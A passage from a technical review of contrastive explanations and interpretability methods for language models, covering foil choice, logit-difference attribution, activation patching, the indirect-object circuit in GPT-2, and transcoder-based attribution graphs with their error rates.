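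Contrastive explanations are shorter, but they can leave out what the listener wanted. In Winikoff's experiment, participants compared full and contrastive explanations in six scenarios, and 104 people were kept for analysis. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no significant preference in the other two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one covered only why a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it, so it omitted the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants hadn't been thinking about tossing.

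In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the foil instead. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62, not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system told participants that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that the AI suggested pilates. It explained that resistance training may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

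To find the foil, the system gave each exercise a score:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

Each g measures how well the exercise suits the person in one respect, such as intensity, flexibility or being indoors, and each w is the importance of that respect. Buçinca and colleagues estimated one set of weights from a kinesiology expert's choices and another from 100 choices by 20 members of the public. The foil was the exercise, other than the AI's suggestion, that scored highest on the public's weights.

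The system then used the expert's weights to compare the two exercises in each respect:

difference = w × (g for the suggestion − g for the foil)

If both exercises fit Natalie's preference for indoor activities equally well, the difference is zero and the explanation leaves that preference out. GPT-4 turned the remaining differences into prose.

The analysis covered 628 people. Each did five tasks alone, then 14 with one kind of help (or none), then five more alone. The scores on the last five tasks, adjusted for how well people did on the first five, were:

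| Help during the middle 14 tasks | Later score without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% |
| Contrastive, with the person's own answer as foil | 43% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% |

People who had seen predicted foils later did significantly better than those who had seen one-sided explanations, which only gave reasons for the AI's suggestion (p = 0.02). While they had help, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (56% with predicted foils, 58% with one-sided explanations). Predicted foils didn't make people more sceptical, as both groups followed the AI 58% of the time when it was wrong.

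It is less clear that predicting the foil caused the improvement, because the advantage over random foils was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). If only matching the listener's own foil mattered, using the person's actual answer should have worked best, but it did slightly, though not significantly, worse than using the predicted one. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because people in that group saw the explanation only after answering, and it was one-sided whenever they had agreed with the AI. Buçinca and colleagues tested people straight after the tasks, so we don't know whether the improvement lasted.

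### Helpful answers and true ones

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging explanations by how much they improve people's decisions. In its reanalysis of two earlier experiments, explanations helped people detect deception but not classify the sentiment of a text. Such experiments can show whether an explanation is useful, and experiments on foils can show which question listeners think someone is asking, but neither kind can show whether the explanation is true of the system.

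Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI in their experiment so that they could control its mistakes. On ten of the 14 tasks, its suggestion came from the expert's weights. On the other four, it came from the public's weights, which made it wrong, but the contrastive explanation still used the expert's weights to justify it. On those four tasks, participants read generally accurate information about the exercises, but not the reason for the system's suggestion.

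The same could happen with a language model. Suppose a model matches each verb to the nearest noun and writes "are" after "The keys to the cabinets". The explanation "because 'keys' is plural" would satisfy most people and teach them correct grammar, but it would be false of this model. To find that out, someone has to change "keys" to "key" and see whether the model still writes "are". In a user study by Yin and Neubig, people used explanations to predict a language model's choice of word, which comes closer to checking an explanation against the model.

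How people feel about an explanation is an even less reliable guide. Winikoff generated the full and contrastive explanations from the same representation of the agent's goals and plans, so both kinds were equally true of the agent. Yet people who read the contrastive ones trusted the systems more, although they didn't rate the explanations as better. In two scenarios, people given no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people given a full one. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, how competent people felt didn't correlate with how much they had learned.

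A listener's satisfaction is therefore evidence about the listener. This is a problem for Gilpin and colleagues' suggestion that an explanation is complete when the questions stop, if they mean when people are satisfied. People can also stop asking without believing that they have reached the end. *The Principle of Sufficient Reason in ordinary cognition* reports four studies with 1,007 participants, who consistently presupposed that facts have explanations, including facts taken from random Wikipedia entries. So someone who accepts "because the plural feature was active" and asks nothing more probably assumes that the feature's activity has an explanation too, but may not need it.

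## Measuring what made a model prefer one token to another

An explanation can satisfy a listener and still be wrong about the model, so researchers need a way to measure what made the model prefer "are" to "is". Most methods start with the difference between the two tokens' logits and divide it among the words of the prompt or the parts of the network.

### What the subtraction removes

Let h be the model's final vector at the last position, and let w_are be the stored output vector for "are". To get the logit, the model multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w_are and adds up the results, which we write as h · w_are. Subtracting the logit for "is" gives:

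logit(are) − logit(is) = h · w_are − h · w_is = h · (w_are − w_is)

We can call the vector in brackets u. If a part v of h supports both verbs equally, so that v · w_are = v · w_is, then v · u = 0, and removing v from h leaves the logit difference unchanged. Vectors in Pythia-70m have 512 entries, so 511 independent directions have no effect on this contrast. Some of them affect other contrasts, such as "are" against "were".

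Each layer adds something to the vector, so h is a sum (apart from a rescaling at the end), and we can split each logit in the same way. Suppose we could trace the parts of the sum back to the words in "The keys to the cabinet", with these made-up results:

| Source | are | is | were | are − is | are − were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "keys" | 5 | 2 | 5 | +3 | 0 |
| "cabinet" | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
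| the rest | 8.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Total (logit) | 14.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 | +1.3 | +0.4 |

If we explained "are" by itself, we would mostly cite the rest, which supplies 8.2 of its 14.2. But the rest adds nearly as much to the other two verbs. "Keys" favors "are" over "is" by 3 but doesn't favor it over "were". The foil can also change whether a word counts for or against "are". "Cabinet" adds 1 to "are" but 3 to "is", so it counts against "are" in the contrast with "is".

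Subtracting one token's logit from the other's is exact, but tracing a logit back to individual input words is not, because attention heads and MLPs combine information from several words in ways that aren't simple sums. Researchers have tried several tracing methods, which can give different results.

### From labels to next words

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, worked with text classifiers, which choose a label instead of a next word. They removed a word or a concept, kept only the part of the final vector that lies along u, and measured how far the fact's share of the probability fell:

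projection of h = u (u · h) / (u · u)

share = p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil))

This share is the conditional probability in Hitchcock's account of contrast. For "are" against "is", it is 79%.

One classifier read short biographies and chose among 27 professions. Removing information about gender had an effect of 0.80 on the choice of "paralegal" rather than "attorney". In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. For the next pair listed, "professor" rather than "teacher", the effect was only 0.23. Another classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another. Words shared by the two sentences helped explain the choice of "follows" over "neutral" (0.43) but not over "contradicts" (0.01).

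The method for removing a concept erases only what a linear test can detect in the last layer. Even if removing gender has no effect, the network might still have used gender in an earlier layer.

Foils don't always make this much difference. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) compared contrastive and ordinary explanations of text classifiers and found that they did not differ, and that both matched human explanations equally well. This is unsurprising for one of its tests, which had only two labels. With two labels, p(foil) is 1 − p(fact), so evidence for one is evidence against the other.

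Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so specifying a foil narrows the question much more than it does for a model with only a few possible outputs. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". An ordinary explanation usually highlights the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". A contrastive explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

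They adapted three existing methods. In the contrastive version of "gradient × input", we calculate how quickly the logit difference would change if the vector for token i, xᵢ, changed slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, and we multiply it by xᵢ:

score(i) = xᵢ · ∇ᵢ [logit(fact) − logit(foil)]

In contrastive erasure, we replace xᵢ with zeros, run the model again, and see how far the difference has fallen:

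score(i) = (difference with token i) − (difference without it)

Erasure measures an actual change in the model's output, but it needs a separate run for every token. Gradients are quicker to compute but only approximate that change. The third method uses only the size of the gradient, so it doesn't show whether a token pushes the model towards the fact or the foil.

Yin and Neubig tested these methods on pairs of sentences such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". Here "sketch" decides the verb's form, so a good explanation should give it a high score. Contrastive methods mostly ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary methods did, and the ordinary methods didn't always do better than random scores. In most cases, the contrastive methods' advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the verb.

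This test assumes that the model follows the grammar. If the model relied on the nearest noun instead, an accurate explanation of its behavior would score badly.

Their user study avoids this problem by asking people to predict the model. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt, two possible next words, and usually an explanation, and guessed which word GPT-2 had preferred. They made 4,000 guesses in all:

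| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 chose the wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% |

Adding a foil helped by only about 1.5 percentage points, though the difference was statistically significant. When GPT-2 was wrong, people did little better than chance, whatever they saw.

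Yin and Neubig also grouped 10,000 foils by which words in the context led GPT-2 to prefer the fact. When the fact was "he", the foils "she", "her" and "herself" formed one group. When the fact was the plural verb "go", singular verbs such as "looks", "needs" and "makes" formed another. We would expect this verb group if GPT-2 treats number as one property across many verbs, but similar scores for the words of a prompt don't prove that a single feature produces them.

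### When the foil drops out of the score

A score can include a foil without being contrastive. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *The Unheard Alternative*, which studies models that translate speech. An Italian translation of "I am curious" needs either the feminine "curiosa" or the masculine "curioso", and the speaker's voice may affect the choice. Their method divides a plot of the sound's frequencies over time into small regions, blanks out random sets of regions over many runs, and averages each region's effect.

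Many studies of text calculate the effect by subtracting probabilities instead of logits. Suppose "curiosa" has a probability of 90% and "curioso" 1%, and blanking a region makes both ten times less likely. The region has no bearing on gender, but it gets a high score:

(0.90 − 0.09) − (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.801

The ordinary score for "curiosa" alone is 0.81, so including the foil barely changes the score. Conti and colleagues therefore used Jacovi and colleagues' share. Blanking the region leaves this share at 98.9%, so the region scores zero. Subtracting logits would also work here, because the share depends only on the logit difference.

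On translations into French, the maps from subtracted probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary, non-contrastive maps, while the maps from shares had a correlation of 0.33. When Conti and colleagues deleted the 2% of the sound that scored highest with subtracted probabilities, the model produced neither form of the word in more than 80% of cases. When they deleted the 20% that scored highest with shares, it still produced one of the two forms in over 30% of cases.

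They also had to handle words made of several tokens. The masculine "professore", for example, is also the beginning of the feminine "professoressa". Multiplying the probabilities of its tokens would count some of the foil's probability towards the fact, so they required the next token to start a new word or be punctuation.

When Conti and colleagues deleted the 5% of the sound ranked most important to a feminine word, the model switched to the masculine in over 70% of the cases where it still produced either form. For masculine words, the rate never rose much above 30%. They suggest that the masculine may be the model's default, in which case there may be nothing in the sound to delete. Pythia-70m defaults to the singular, so there may likewise be no word that caused it to choose "is".

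The same group applied the method in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025). They found that the more accurate of two kinds of model relied on first-person pronouns such as "I" to connect a gendered word to the speaker, and drew on a wide range of frequencies rather than mainly on pitch. They based this on the 37% to 47% of examples in which deleting up to 20% of the sound changed the word's gender, so it may not hold for the other examples.

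### Editing the prompt until the reply changes

All of these methods need a particular foil and access to the model's scores. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) explains whole replies using only the model's input and output text. Its method, CELL, blanks out part of the prompt, has a second model fill the gap, sends the new prompt to the original model, and scores the new reply against the old one. It repeats this from the most promising edits until the score passes a threshold or it reaches a limit on the number of runs. The score can measure how strongly the new reply contradicts the old one, or how much less helpful it is.

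For example, a Llama model described political trends as complex when the prompt mentioned "right-wing conservatism", but gave a contradictory reply when the prompt mentioned only "conservatism". The explanation for the first reply is that the prompt included "right-wing". In tests on 500 prompts, CELL found contradictory replies for 58% to 79%, depending on the size of the model and of the pieces of the prompt that CELL replaced.

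Each explanation comes from editing the prompt and generating a second reply, so it doesn't depend on an estimate of what would have happened. But the edits that led to contradictions changed about 19% to 32% of the prompt's words on average, and the search doesn't check afterward that every edit was necessary. If the model's words are sampled at random, the unedited prompt could also have produced a contradictory reply.

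CELL's foil is also unusual because the user asks only for some contradictory reply, and the search determines which one. The user learns why the model gave its reply rather than the one the search found, which may not be the alternative they had in mind.

### Explaining mistakes on real tasks

Prompts such as "Can you stop the dog from" are short, and it is fairly obvious which words should matter. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied mistakes on four standard benchmarks. The fact was the first wrong token in the model's answer, and the foil was a token that would have put the answer right. The mistakes came from small models in the Qwen3 family, mostly the one with 0.6 billion parameters:

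| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Average length in tokens | Failures with a usable foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | acting as an agent | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | writing code | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

They chose each pair of tokens in four steps:

1. Four large language models each name the first wrong token, and people check the cases where at least two agree.
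2. The researchers look for a foil among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens at that point. If none is suitable, they try the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and then choose one by hand.
3. They put the foil in place of the wrong token and keep the pair only if the model goes on to a correct answer.
4. They keep the pair only if the wrong token's logit is higher by more than 1, which means odds of at least 2.7 to 1. Differences in numerical precision alone can shift a logit difference by about 0.5.

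The search for a foil excluded 67% of the failures on IFEval and 68% on GAIA2. On EvalPlus, finding the first wrong token was the bigger obstacle (43%). The remaining cases are near misses, in which changing one token would have made the answer correct. The findings may not apply to failures where the model would have gone wrong anyway, which seem to be the majority.

Tan and colleagues tried other plausible foils in 12 cases. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same. They take this to suggest that their conclusions don't depend much on the exact foil. But the foils they tried were all plausible replacements for the same mistake. "Is" and "were" are both plausible replacements for "are", yet they need entirely different explanations.

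Tan and colleagues divided up the logit difference with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts at the output and splits the difference among the last-layer activations that produced it, then splits each of those amounts among the activations in the layer before, and so on until each input token has a score. Tokens with positive scores favour the mistake, and those with negative scores favour the foil.

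On every benchmark except MATH, these scores were enough to explain most of the usable cases. The most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token. In one prompt, a user asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare and banned commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, as it did in the 4-billion-parameter model, but it did not in the smallest one.

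This is an explanation by absence, the kind Lavelle and colleagues defend, with the larger model as the comparison. Without that model, we would have only our own view of how much the word should have counted.

In other cases, the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant token. One coding task was to list the even digits between a and b, regardless of which was larger. The model started its range at "a" instead of the smaller of the two, and an "(a" elsewhere in the prompt strongly supported that choice. Of 20 IFEval cases, 14 showed too little weight on relevant tokens, one showed too much on irrelevant tokens, and five showed both.

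These patterns depend on human judgement. Before the two annotators discussed their definitions, they agreed on the pattern in only 39% of IFEval cases, 40% of MATH cases and 58% of EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed in 83% of a set of 24 EvalPlus cases.

When the token scores were uninformative, Tan and colleagues drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are token positions at each layer, rather than the learned features that other researchers use, and its edges show how much of the score passes from one node to another. In one example, the user asked for two names for a tonic, written in double angle brackets, and told the model to repeat the request before answering. After repeating it, the model should have opened the brackets, but it wrote "First", the next word of the prompt, so it seems to have kept copying.

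The logit difference in favour of "First" was 5.25. In the graph, support for the brackets jumped from 6.7 to 14.0 at layer 16 and overtook support for "First", but "First" regained the lead in the later layers. This shows that information about the brackets reached the end of the prompt and that later layers outweighed it, but not why those layers favoured "First".

Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even with a graph. In one, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4. The next digit should have been 1, but the model wrote 0. Both digits depend on the numbers 1.0175 and 20, so knowing that these tokens mattered doesn't explain the error unless we also know what the network did with them. The graph can't show this, because it sums all the activity at each position in each layer into one number. Tan and colleagues suggest that such errors may need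 tracing neuron by neuron.

In the graph for another mathematical error, by contrast, most of the support for the wrong token came from the marker that opens the text and from what Tan and colleagues call the model's internal bias. Very little came from the reasoning in the prompt. The bias is what remains at the final position after they subtract everything that arrives along the graph's edges. The term therefore labels what the tracing left unexplained, which still has causes in the network.

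Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval failures and tracked Olmo-3-7B-Think through its later training. Larger models and later versions mostly moved towards the foil, and the token scores moved with them. They regard this as evidence that the models improved for the right reasons. The overall fall in the scores is weak evidence for that, because the scores roughly add up to the logit difference and so must fall when the model gets the token right. The scores for the words stating the instruction are more informative. These words went from neutral or unhelpful in the smallest model to clearly favouring the foil in the larger ones.

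### Outputs that become inputs

In a longer reply, it can be unclear what may count as an answer, because the model's earlier words are input for its later ones. The same word can be both something we want to explain and part of the explanation for a later word. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If we ask what helped the model predict "noir", the words "Le chien est" are a good answer, because they make an adjective likely. If we ask which part of the prompt "noir" came from, the answer is "black".

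Nguyen argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until someone has specified five things:

- the score to be divided, such as a logit or a probability
- what stays fixed
- the output to be explained
- the process that generates the text
- which tokens or other items are eligible to receive a share

The last item determines where the explanation can end. The researcher chooses it, as they choose which variables are exogenous in a causal model.

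Nguyen measured how much this matters on 120 factual questions, using the model OLMoE. With every token eligible, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the markers that structure the chat 36%. The model wrote its earlier words in response to the question, so some of their influence comes from the question too. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such figures that the question mattered less than the model's own words.

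When Nguyen held the earlier words fixed and made only the prompt's tokens eligible for attribution, their ranking also changed. On average, only 56% of the top five tokens stayed the same.

In the French example, the explanation depends on the foil. The model wrote "noir" rather than "blanc" because the prompt had "black". It wrote "noir" rather than the feminine "noire" because "chien" is masculine, and it had written "chien" because the prompt had "dog". If the prompt had been about a chair, the translation would have been "La chaise est noire". But if we hold "Le chien est" fixed and score only the prompt, we leave out the influence "dog" had through "chien", so "dog" may get little credit for the masculine ending. As Nguyen notes, these scores add up to the prompt's contribution given the words already written, not to everything that influenced the choice.

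Using a foil removes the need to make one of the choices on Nguyen's list, whether to explain a token's logit or the logarithm of its probability. The two gave noticeably different rankings of the prompt tokens when the target was a single token (a correlation of 0.57), but they must agree for a contrast between two tokens, because the sum over the vocabulary that normalizes the probabilities cancels.

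### From scores to causes

Saying that "keys" contributed +3 also doesn't specify what "keys" is being compared with. This comparison is the contrast in the answer, "because C rather than D", and each method uses a different D. Yin and Neubig's erasure compares "keys" with a vector of zeros. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces selected tokens with the end-of-text marker, keeps the reply fixed, and divides the change in the reply's score among the replaced tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the token's position in the prompt but allows any token in the vocabulary to fill it.

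None of these is simply the prompt without "keys". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary language models never learn to treat a vector of zeros as missing information, so a model's response to one may partly reflect how unfamiliar the input is. Models trained to fill in masked words do have a marker for missing information.

For a question about number, "key" is a better comparison because it differs from "keys" in little besides number. In a model with a singular default, blanking "keys" may give similar results to replacing it with "key". If the model has a feature that promotes singular verbs, the results could be quite different.

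Even with a good comparison, a score of +3 for "keys" doesn't mean that the logit difference would fall by 3 without it. If the prompt began "These keys", both words would mark the plural. Erasing either one might change very little because the other would still be there, so both could score near zero even though the model relied on them together. A method that divides the whole difference among the words would give each of the two part of it. Neither result is a mistake, but only erasure measures the effect of removing one word.

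Nguyen used integrated gradients, which scores input tokens by adding up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. In theory, the scores add up to the whole change in the logit between the two inputs. In OLMoE, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, the total was typically off by 47% of that change, even with 200 steps along the path. Holding the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the error to 17%. Still, for 91% of the words tested, deleting the highest-scoring tokens first lowered the logit faster than deleting tokens in random order. How well the scores added up was only weakly related to how well they did on this deletion test.

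Deleting or replacing tokens therefore gives better evidence of cause than the scores do. When Tan and colleagues did this for 60 of their failures, masking an average of 1.7 of the highest-scoring tokens always made the model drop its mistake. With simple gradients, it took 3.7 tokens. But they counted any move away from the wrong token, whether or not the model chose the foil. Their result supports the scores as an explanation of why the model made the mistake, but gives weaker support for them as an explanation of why it chose the mistake rather than that foil. Conti and colleagues used a stricter test that counted only switches from one form of the word to the other.

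All the methods that score a prompt take the token as the smallest unit. A score can identify "keys" as the word that made the difference, but not whether it mattered that "keys" is plural, that it is a noun, or that it refers to small metal objects. The plural is a good guess, since "are" and its foil "is" differ in number. To check, we can replace "keys" with "locks" and then with "key". If the model still prefers "are" after "locks" but prefers "is" after "key", the plural is probably responsible, though we still won't know how the network represents it.

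## Tracing a preference through the network's internal steps

Changing "keys" to "key" in a prompt alters thousands of activations at once, so a researcher can't tell from the new output which ones mattered. Activation patching tests them separately. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, then runs it on the first prompt again but overwrites one activation, such as one attention head's output at one position, with its value from the second prompt. The model recomputes everything that depends on that activation, and the researcher measures how much the logit difference changes.

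Suppose the logit difference between "are" and "is" is 1.3 after "The keys to the cabinet" and −1.3 after "The key to the cabinet". If copying one head's output from the second prompt into the first lowers the difference from 1.3 to 0, that output closes half of the 2.6 gap between the prompts. Yao and colleagues' 83% for pythia-1b is the same kind of measurement for a whole route instead of one head.

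### "Mary" rather than "John"

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used patching to explain how GPT-2 small predicts the name of the person who receives something. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. One of their prompts was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the fact is "Mary" and the foil is "John". Across 100,000 prompts of this kind, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

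The changed prompts kept the sentence but used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing identifies one person as the recipient. The next step was path patching, a narrower technique that changes a head's output only in the input to one chosen later part of the network.

Tracing backwards from the logits revealed three late heads whose patching sharply lowered the logit difference. These "name movers" attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whichever name they attend to. Four earlier heads reduce their attention to "John", using information from heads that detect a repeated name. So the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John" because "John" had appeared twice.

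If that is right, the model should make more errors when "Mary" also appears twice. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead.

The full circuit has 26 heads. It still produced 87% of the original logit difference when Wang and colleagues fixed every other head's output at its average over the changed prompts. But they left the MLPs untouched, and the model can't do the task without those after the first layer.

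The circuit also explains only why the model preferred "Mary" to "John". It doesn't explain why the model preferred "Mary" to "the", for example. "Mary" had an average probability of 49%, so about half of the probability went to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses this test, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small, while Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred "Mary" to "John" 99.3% of the time. The accuracy may be lower because it requires "Mary" to be more probable than every other word.

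### What the changed prompt holds fixed

Patching fits Lipton's difference condition well, since it is a search for a cause that is present in one case and missing from a similar one. It also supplies a rule he lacked for finding the "corresponding" event, which is the same head's output at the same position in the other run. Copying the activation across also tests difference closure, in Lavelle and colleagues' sense.

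However, Wang and colleagues' changed prompts use three unrelated names, so they don't lead the model to write the foil, "John", either. To get a run that ends in "John", we could change only the giver, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to".

Patching detects only what differs between the runs, so the two kinds of changed prompt would reveal different causes. Suppose a head detects that a name has occurred twice, but not which name. Its output would be the same whether Mary or John was the giver, so patching between those prompts would miss it. Patching from a prompt with three unrelated names could find it. The changed prompt therefore determines which shared causes the explanation leaves out, even though the logit difference already specifies the foil.

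Patching can also miss causes that have a substitute. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. If we tested only whether the output depended on the name movers, they would hardly count as causes. Wang and colleagues had found them with path patching, which kept the other heads at their original values. The definition of actual cause that Miller borrowed from Halpern and Pearl also allows this.

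It is hard to know when a circuit is complete because some components can substitute for others. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect their circuit and the full model differently. Removing some of these sets left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the original logit difference. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* traces such missing components to "OR gates", where either of two routes is enough, and finds that standard methods often detect only part of an OR gate.

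### Attribution graphs

A single attention head may do many unrelated jobs, so knowing that it mattered doesn't settle what it contributed. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed a method that traces influence between smaller units and needs only one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin with a transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the computation instead of rewriting its result. In their cross-layer version, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. (They call the latents features.)

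Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement built with a 10-million-latent transcoder had the same top next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were all ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

Since that leaves a large gap, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected copy for each prompt they want to explain. They add the transcoder's error back at every layer and position. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each position, and the factors that rescale the activations. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

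Freezing these parts makes the total input to each latent a simple sum. The contribution of a source latent s to a target t, which is the weight of the edge between them in the graph, is:

edge(s → t) = (activity of s) × (effect on t of one unit of s)

The second factor adds up the effects of every direct route from s to t, including those through frozen attention heads. Suppose a plural latent at "keys" has an activity of 3, and each unit of activity adds 0.4 to the input of a latent at "cabinet" that promotes plural verbs. The edge is then 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the second latent's total input is 2, the plural latent supplies 60% of it.

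A foil can be added at the last step. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a public version of the method, can trace back from the difference between two logits. If those logits are for "are" and "is", a latent that directly raises both equally gets an edge of zero. The paper's graph for "The keys on the cabinet" in Gemma-2-2b includes a latent that responds at the end of plural subjects.

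Earlier edges, which have no such foil, measure what a latent contributes compared with contributing nothing, so they explain why the next latent was active rather than inactive. The choice of "is" as the foil still affects which earlier latents seem important, because their importance depends on their paths to the output.

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and divide by the total entering the same target. If A is the table of these shares, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is:

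B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The sum ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops. Researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which usually removes about nine in ten nodes. Because the calculation ignores signs, the remaining nodes can include latents that opposed the output. Researchers then label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.

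### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. Both groups then support "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

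To test the graph, they suppressed the Dallas latents in the original model. The Texas latents weakened, the ones promoting capitals barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found latents for California. When they suppressed Texas and activated California in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the contrastive explanation that the model wrote "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because its Texas latents were active rather than its California ones.

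Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma-2-2b, and the top answer changed from "Austin" (44%) to "Sacramento" (30%). But they had to multiply the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their value in the Oakland prompt. Exchanging the two at their normal strengths would have been a cleaner test. Ameisen and colleagues also needed such exaggerated changes, and they suspect that the latents capture only part of each mechanism.

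Ameisen and colleagues calculated the influence between pairs of latents across 20 prompts, and it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier latent. The calculated influence was a much worse predictor of effects many layers later. The Dallas example is also one of the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

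### Input tokens and bias terms

Some paths through a graph end at the prompt's tokens, because nothing comes before them in a single pass through the network. But if the model wrote some of those tokens itself, a researcher can make another graph for the pass that produced them.

A bias term is a constant that the network or the transcoder adds for every prompt. An explanation of a single pass can also properly end at the network's own biases, because training fixed them beforehand. They can help explain a default, such as a preference for singular verbs, but they can't by themselves explain why two prompts had different outputs.

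Transcoders may or may not have biases. Ameisen and colleagues use none, while Hanna and colleagues' formula has one for reading activations and one for writing them. If an MLP adds roughly the same vector on every prompt, a transcoder without biases must either represent that vector with latents or leave it in the error. The same contribution can therefore appear as a bias in one graph and as latents or error in another.

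### What the latents leave out

The corrections that make the copy match the original appear in the graph as error nodes. Nothing leads into an error node because the explanation is incomplete there. The original network computed that part of the activations too, so it has causes, but the latents don't describe it. In Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders, the reconstruction error was 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

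Sometimes the errors make it impossible to trace a response back to the prompt. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. The graph included latents connected with refusal, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated those latents. In their part of *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a review by researchers from several organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that error nodes prevent researchers from tracing important circuits in many cases.

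Better transcoders have reduced the problem only a little. The usual TopK method allows a fixed number of active latents in each layer, although the middle layers are much harder to reconstruct. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, set one limit for the whole network and let the layers compete for it. They tested both methods, and the older JumpReLU type that Ameisen and colleagues used, on 100 prompts with Qwen3-8B-Base:

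| Transcoder | Active latents per token | Share of each node's input not from errors | Share of total influence not from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 89.7% | 58.9% |
| Fixed number per layer | 360 | 89.4% | 57.7% |
| One limit for all layers | 360 | 90.2% | 61.7% |

The values in the last column are lower than those in the column before it because a path has several steps and an error can occur at any of them. Even with the best method, 38% of the influence on the output began at error nodes.

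Making a replacement model behave more like the original doesn't necessarily increase the share of influence that is free of errors. The 2025 review describes further training that brought a replacement's predictions closer to GPT-2's but slightly lowered that share, from 72.3% to 70.5%.

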